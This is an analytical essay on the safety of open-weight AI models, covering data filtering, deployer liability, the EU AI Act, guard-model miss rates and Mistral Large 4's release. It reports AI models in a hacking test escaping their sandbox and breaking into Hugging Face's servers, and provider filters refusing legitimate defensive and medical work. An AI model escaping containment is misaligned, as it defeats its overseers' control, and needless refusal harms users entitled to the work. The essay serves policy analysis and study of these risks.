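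A developer may also be able to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, the American start-up that worked with Bridgewater, suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology depends on specific findings in a limited set of documents. A model trained without those documents might lack that knowledge and still be good at everything else. The company calls this an open research question, since a capable model might work out the missing findings.

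*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to filter training data. Filtering out whole scientific domains seems to produce fairly durable safeguards, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss didn't work and another method also discarded many harmless documents. The effects of filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, don't last. If these findings hold up, data filtering, the developer's most durable method, works best on subjects where deployers' policies would agree and worst on speech, where they differ.

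For cybersecurity, the first premise is neither clearly true nor clearly false. A company that wants to repair a flaw often has to prove first that an attacker could use it, and an attacker would take the same step. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defence among the unsolved problems of data filtering. Much of the argument about open weights in 2026 has been about cybersecurity.

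### Careful, careless and malicious deployers

The online pharmacy knows its customers better than Mistral does, and it decides what its assistant can do. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that in such cases whoever controlled a choice should answer for its results. Someone who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project, but the project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its own code.

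The principle supports the second premise but also limits it. In the essay, product builders are responsible for permissions and deployment, while developers are responsible for testing a model and deciding whether to release it. A pharmacy can't test whether a model will help with weapons before the developer publishes it. The pharmacy should therefore be responsible for its own assistant, but not for everything the model can do when others use it.

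How well these safeguards protect the public depends on the deployer. A careful deployer writes precise questions, tests its thresholds and has staff who read the alerts, while a careless one leaves the filter out, or installs it with the default threshold and never looks at the results. Fines and lawsuits can make careless deployers more careful, and a cheap filter that is easy to install also helps. A malicious deployer, such as a gang that uses a model to write fraudulent messages, won't install a safeguard because it wants the output the safeguard would block. It can be held responsible only after someone has found it.

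For everyday abuse, what matters is the total. If deployers who handle 95% of the traffic filter it well, most of the abuse disappears. For an attack that could kill thousands, a single deployer is enough. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being someone who would use it for such an attack. The chance that at least one of them would is:

1 - (1 - 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

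The numbers are invented, and the result matters only if the model would give such a person real help. That depends on the model, and its developer can test it before anyone else.

#### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and its terms differ slightly from everyday usage. A "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system professionally. The pharmacy is probably both, because it assembles its own assistant and uses it.

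| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Mistral | Document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of such a model with "systemic risk" | The developer of a very large model | Also evaluate and attack-test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
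| Provider of an AI system | A pharmacy that builds its own assistant | Make sure customers know they are talking to AI; for high-risk uses, also manage risks, test and document |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants | Follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs |

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

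The EU's AI Act exempts developers from most of its documentation requirements if they publish a model's weights under a free and open licence. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have to test them whether or not the weights are open, so EU law follows the second premise for ordinary products but not for the most capable models.

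Courts haven't settled who is liable if an open model is involved in harm. Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases an open model that someone later uses in a large attack.

### Whether a deployer's own filter is adequate

Careful deployers could already run their own guard models before August 2026. But Shieldstral is fast and uses little memory, so the third premise now holds for more of them, particularly small ones and those that can't send messages outside their own systems.

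Whether the filter is adequate depends on what a miss costs. When Reflection tested Shieldstral under its own policy, the model let through 10 of 139 forbidden HarmBench requests, or about 7%. A forum can live with that rate for insults. But someone who tried ten different requests, each with the same independent chance of getting through, would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 - (129/139)¹⁰ ≈ 0.53, or 53%

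Real attempts to get past the filter aren't independent, and nine alerts from one account should bring in a moderator before the tenth attempt. Still, a filter that misses one violation in 14 can't be the only barrier against a harm that must never happen. Because the weights are open, an attacker can also study a private copy of the filter before approaching the product. This practice is less useful because the attacker wouldn't know the deployer's questions and thresholds.

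A guard model isn't the deployer's only safeguard. In the dri.es essay's example, an AI agent proposes to delete an article from a website. The website's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether a person has to approve the deletion and whether anyone can undo it. Such limits work even when a filter misses something. But they protect better against wrong actions than against dangerous information, because a deployer can't take back information that someone has already read.

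The third premise is therefore reasonable for careful deployers that have the staff to run a filter, and for harms where a few misses are tolerable. Shieldstral increases the number of careful deployers that can run a filter, but it does not change which harms allow for a few misses.

### From willing deployers to published weights

A developer that publishes weights gives the model not only to companies that build products, but also to people who build no product and have no customers to protect. So the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true of every company that builds a product.

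Casper and colleagues think input and output filters are valuable to release alongside an open model, but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. People can also remove an open model's built-in safeguards. A guard model therefore protects only the users of products whose deployers want to use it.

The developer also can't undo the release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. After publication, a developer no longer decides what happens to its model, and none of the three premises addresses whether publishing it is safe.

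A supporter of open weights can reply that one more model makes little difference if people can already get similar ones. The dri.es essay applies this reasoning to governments, arguing that they should block a release only if they have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, the essay's author had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached that level, but thought one eventually would.

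The test makes sense for a single decision but less so for a long series of them. If every developer compares its model with the most capable one already available, each release can look harmless. Yet ten releases that each add 5% to some measure of dangerous capability add 63% in total. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, raises a similar worry about OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. To test the model, OpenAI had trained it to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. The paper calls this comparison a moving target, made without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The paper recommends shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models.

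#### Amodei: test capable models, open or closed

Dario Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, doesn't want to ban open ones. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring American companies from using Chinese models, since the people who misuse AI for attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

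He proposed three measures. The first two, which concern China, are stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs. The third, which bears directly on the founders' argument, would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

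Amodei accepted several points in the industry's July letter, including that open weights give customers more control. He disputed that broad access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones, but wanted tests to settle the question instead of either side assuming the answer.

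This position would allow Shieldstral and most open models. It conflicts with the founders' argument only at the fourth step, because a developer would have to show that a capable model is safe enough before any deployer could take charge of it. Supporters of open weights would first want to know how dangerous a model would have to be for a regulator to stop its release, which the statement doesn't specify.

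Amodei's company would gain if testing slowed its open competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can comply with testing rules more easily than a small open-source team. It still thinks exempting smaller developers is the right structure, but says AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

#### Thinking Machines: widen access in stages

Thinking Machines publishes weights itself, so its conditions for release can't be dismissed as a closed company's defence of its business. Before a release, it asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning that organisations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress.

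Thinking Machines proposes to widen access step by step. A small group would first use the model through an API, then the public would use it under monitoring, and later the weights might be released. Between public access and any release of the weights, customers could retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still watch for misuse and revoke access. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in this stage. Each step should depend on evidence from the one before, and the process need not end with open weights.

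Thinking Machines applied part of this to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Besides the company's internal tests, four outside organisations examined Inkling for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and attempts to escape human control. The company then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, because it doesn't regard refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. These versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what people could already get from existing open models, so the company released the originals.

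That last test addresses the gap in the founders' argument most directly, because a version trained to comply indicates what a malicious deployer might get out of the model, while a refusal rate only describes how it behaves for people who don't modify it. The company's conclusion still rests on a comparison with existing open models, so the worry about many small steps applies here too. Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each stage, and that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

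Thinking Machines also argues for openness on the grounds that defenders everywhere can build guard models only if they can retrain capable models. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-OSS-Safeguard by retraining its open gpt-oss models.

### When closed models refuse the wrong people

Supporters of open weights can also point out that safeguards held by developers fail, and sometimes harm the people they should protect. Two cases from 2026 come up often.

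#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their refusals for the tests. According to Mishcon de Reya, the models escaped the isolated test environment through a flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, and by then Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion.

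*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Safety guardrails made those models refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NVIDIA, writing for an alliance that includes Mistral, identifies the model as GLM 5.2 and says that Hugging Face ran it on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

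The case is good evidence that a provider's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender when the defender most needs help, and that an open model is a valuable fallback. It supports the first premise in the field where that premise is most contested. But Hugging Face could have done the work with a closed model if the provider had verified its identity in advance and allowed it to analyse attacks. Mishcon de Reya thinks such tiered access, with real accountability, is probably the better answer.

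The case also undermines the third premise. OpenAI had full control over its models and their safeguards, a legitimate reason to reduce the refusals, and far more expertise than most deployers, yet its remaining precautions failed. The intruder was a closed model, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent such accidents, though the case doesn't show that publishing the weights would have made them less likely.

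#### Claude Fable 5's filter

When the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request as too risky, a weaker model answers instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis found this happened to 8 to 9% of tasks, according to The Decoder. A medical physicist called the model unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users reported that the filter treated analyzing MRI scans as bioterrorism. Anthropic later tightened the filter after finding a safety problem, and said the stricter version blocked harmless coding tasks more often. The checks also require Anthropic to store what users send and receive for up to 30 days, or up to two years after a violation.

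A hospital running an open model with Shieldstral is the best example of what Mistral's approach offers a careful deployer. The hospital could ask a narrower question, such as "Does this request seek help with making a radiological weapon?", test it on its own physicists' messages, and keep those messages in-house.

The 8 to 9%, however, counts every task that went to the weaker model, whether or not the filter was right to send it there, so it isn't an error rate. A testing company's tasks also differ from a hospital's, and the users still received an answer, though a worse one. A deployer's own filter can be more intrusive. Shieldstral flagged a third of the harmless posts in the Bluesky study. But the hospital can change the question or the threshold when physicists complain.

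Adding Shieldstral to a closed model would not have solved the hospital's problem or Hugging Face's, because the provider's own checks would still have applied. A deployer can remove those checks only if it has the main model's weights or the provider is willing to make exceptions.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral soon released a much more powerful model, Large 4, in two stages. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, nearly 300 times as many as Shieldstral, and Mistral promotes it for programming and cyber defence. The company offered a preview through its API on 6 October 2026. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, it planned to publish the weights three weeks later, after testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. It published them on 29 October.

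In its preview post, Mistral objected to "provider-level refusals" because they can block legitimate security research. On a test that asks a model to reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Lample told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that open weights also let companies build defences without fearing that the model will disappear.

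#### What Mistral tested and published

During the preview, selected partners and state authorities attacked the model in realistic settings, using a version with less moderation and greater cyber abilities. The preview resembles the staged access that Thinking Machines recommends and the staged releases that Mistral's founders promised investors in 2023. Outsiders can't judge how thorough the testing was. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Mistral describes the early testers only as governments and enterprises.

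Mistral published a refusal rate for malicious cyber requests alongside the weights, averaged over the relevant prompts in three public test sets. Large 4 refused 96.6%, up from about 95% for the preview. Mistral measured 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral says Large 4 can still handle legitimate defensive tasks without refusing unnecessarily. Stanciuc reports that it scored 79% at release on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws.

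A refusal rate of 96.6% means the model complied with about one malicious request in 29. The figure covers only cyber requests to the model as Mistral released it. It does not cover requests about biological weapons, where the case for a rule shared by all deployers is strongest, or copies of the model that someone has retrained to comply.

Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 might help with real attacks, according to *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the release. Mistral added that the model had refused attempts to attack live targets while the company was monitoring requests. Mistral could monitor these requests only because they passed through its own servers, so it can't see requests to copies that people have downloaded.

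Antipov also reports that Mistral is preparing a separate version for vetted corporate partners, who may use it to test only their own systems or systems whose owners have agreed to the testing. So Mistral intends to decide for itself who gets a model with fewer restrictions for its most sensitive uses.

#### Built-in safeguards instead of Shieldstral

Mistral describes Large 4's guardrails as built into the model, and neither that description nor Antipov's account of the safeguards mentions Shieldstral. A deployer could easily run Shieldstral alongside Large 4, though. Even the compressed version of Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's large data-centre processors, so adding Shieldstral would raise the deployer's costs very little by comparison.

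Large 4 also needs processors that ordinary home computers lack, although a malicious user could rent them. Companies that want to sell access to the model need a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral could use that licence to require safeguards from the hosts that serve most users, but this would not stop someone who ignores licences.

Mistral deliberately left built-in safeguards out of Mistral 7B, but it later trained them into its largest model and advertised the highest refusal rate it had measured among open models. It still follows the first half of the fourth step, releasing the weights, but has moved away from the second half. The change makes sense if a trillion-parameter model can do more harm than Mistral 7B could, but Amodei and Thinking Machines give the same reason for testing models before release.

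The law probably gives Mistral less choice than it had in 2023. Franzen reports that it trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, each of which can perform around 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed for 60 days, that comes to:

4,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵

The processors would have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations even at a fifth of their full speed, which would be low for a large training run. Large 4 is therefore probably presumed to pose systemic risk, which obliges Mistral to evaluate the model and reduce its risks whatever its deployers do.

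LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that releasing Mistral Large 4's weights revealed little about its strengths and flaws, but reported that the security company Orange Cyberdefense plans to test the model in depth. Open weights make such testing easier, as Mistral's founders argued in 2023.
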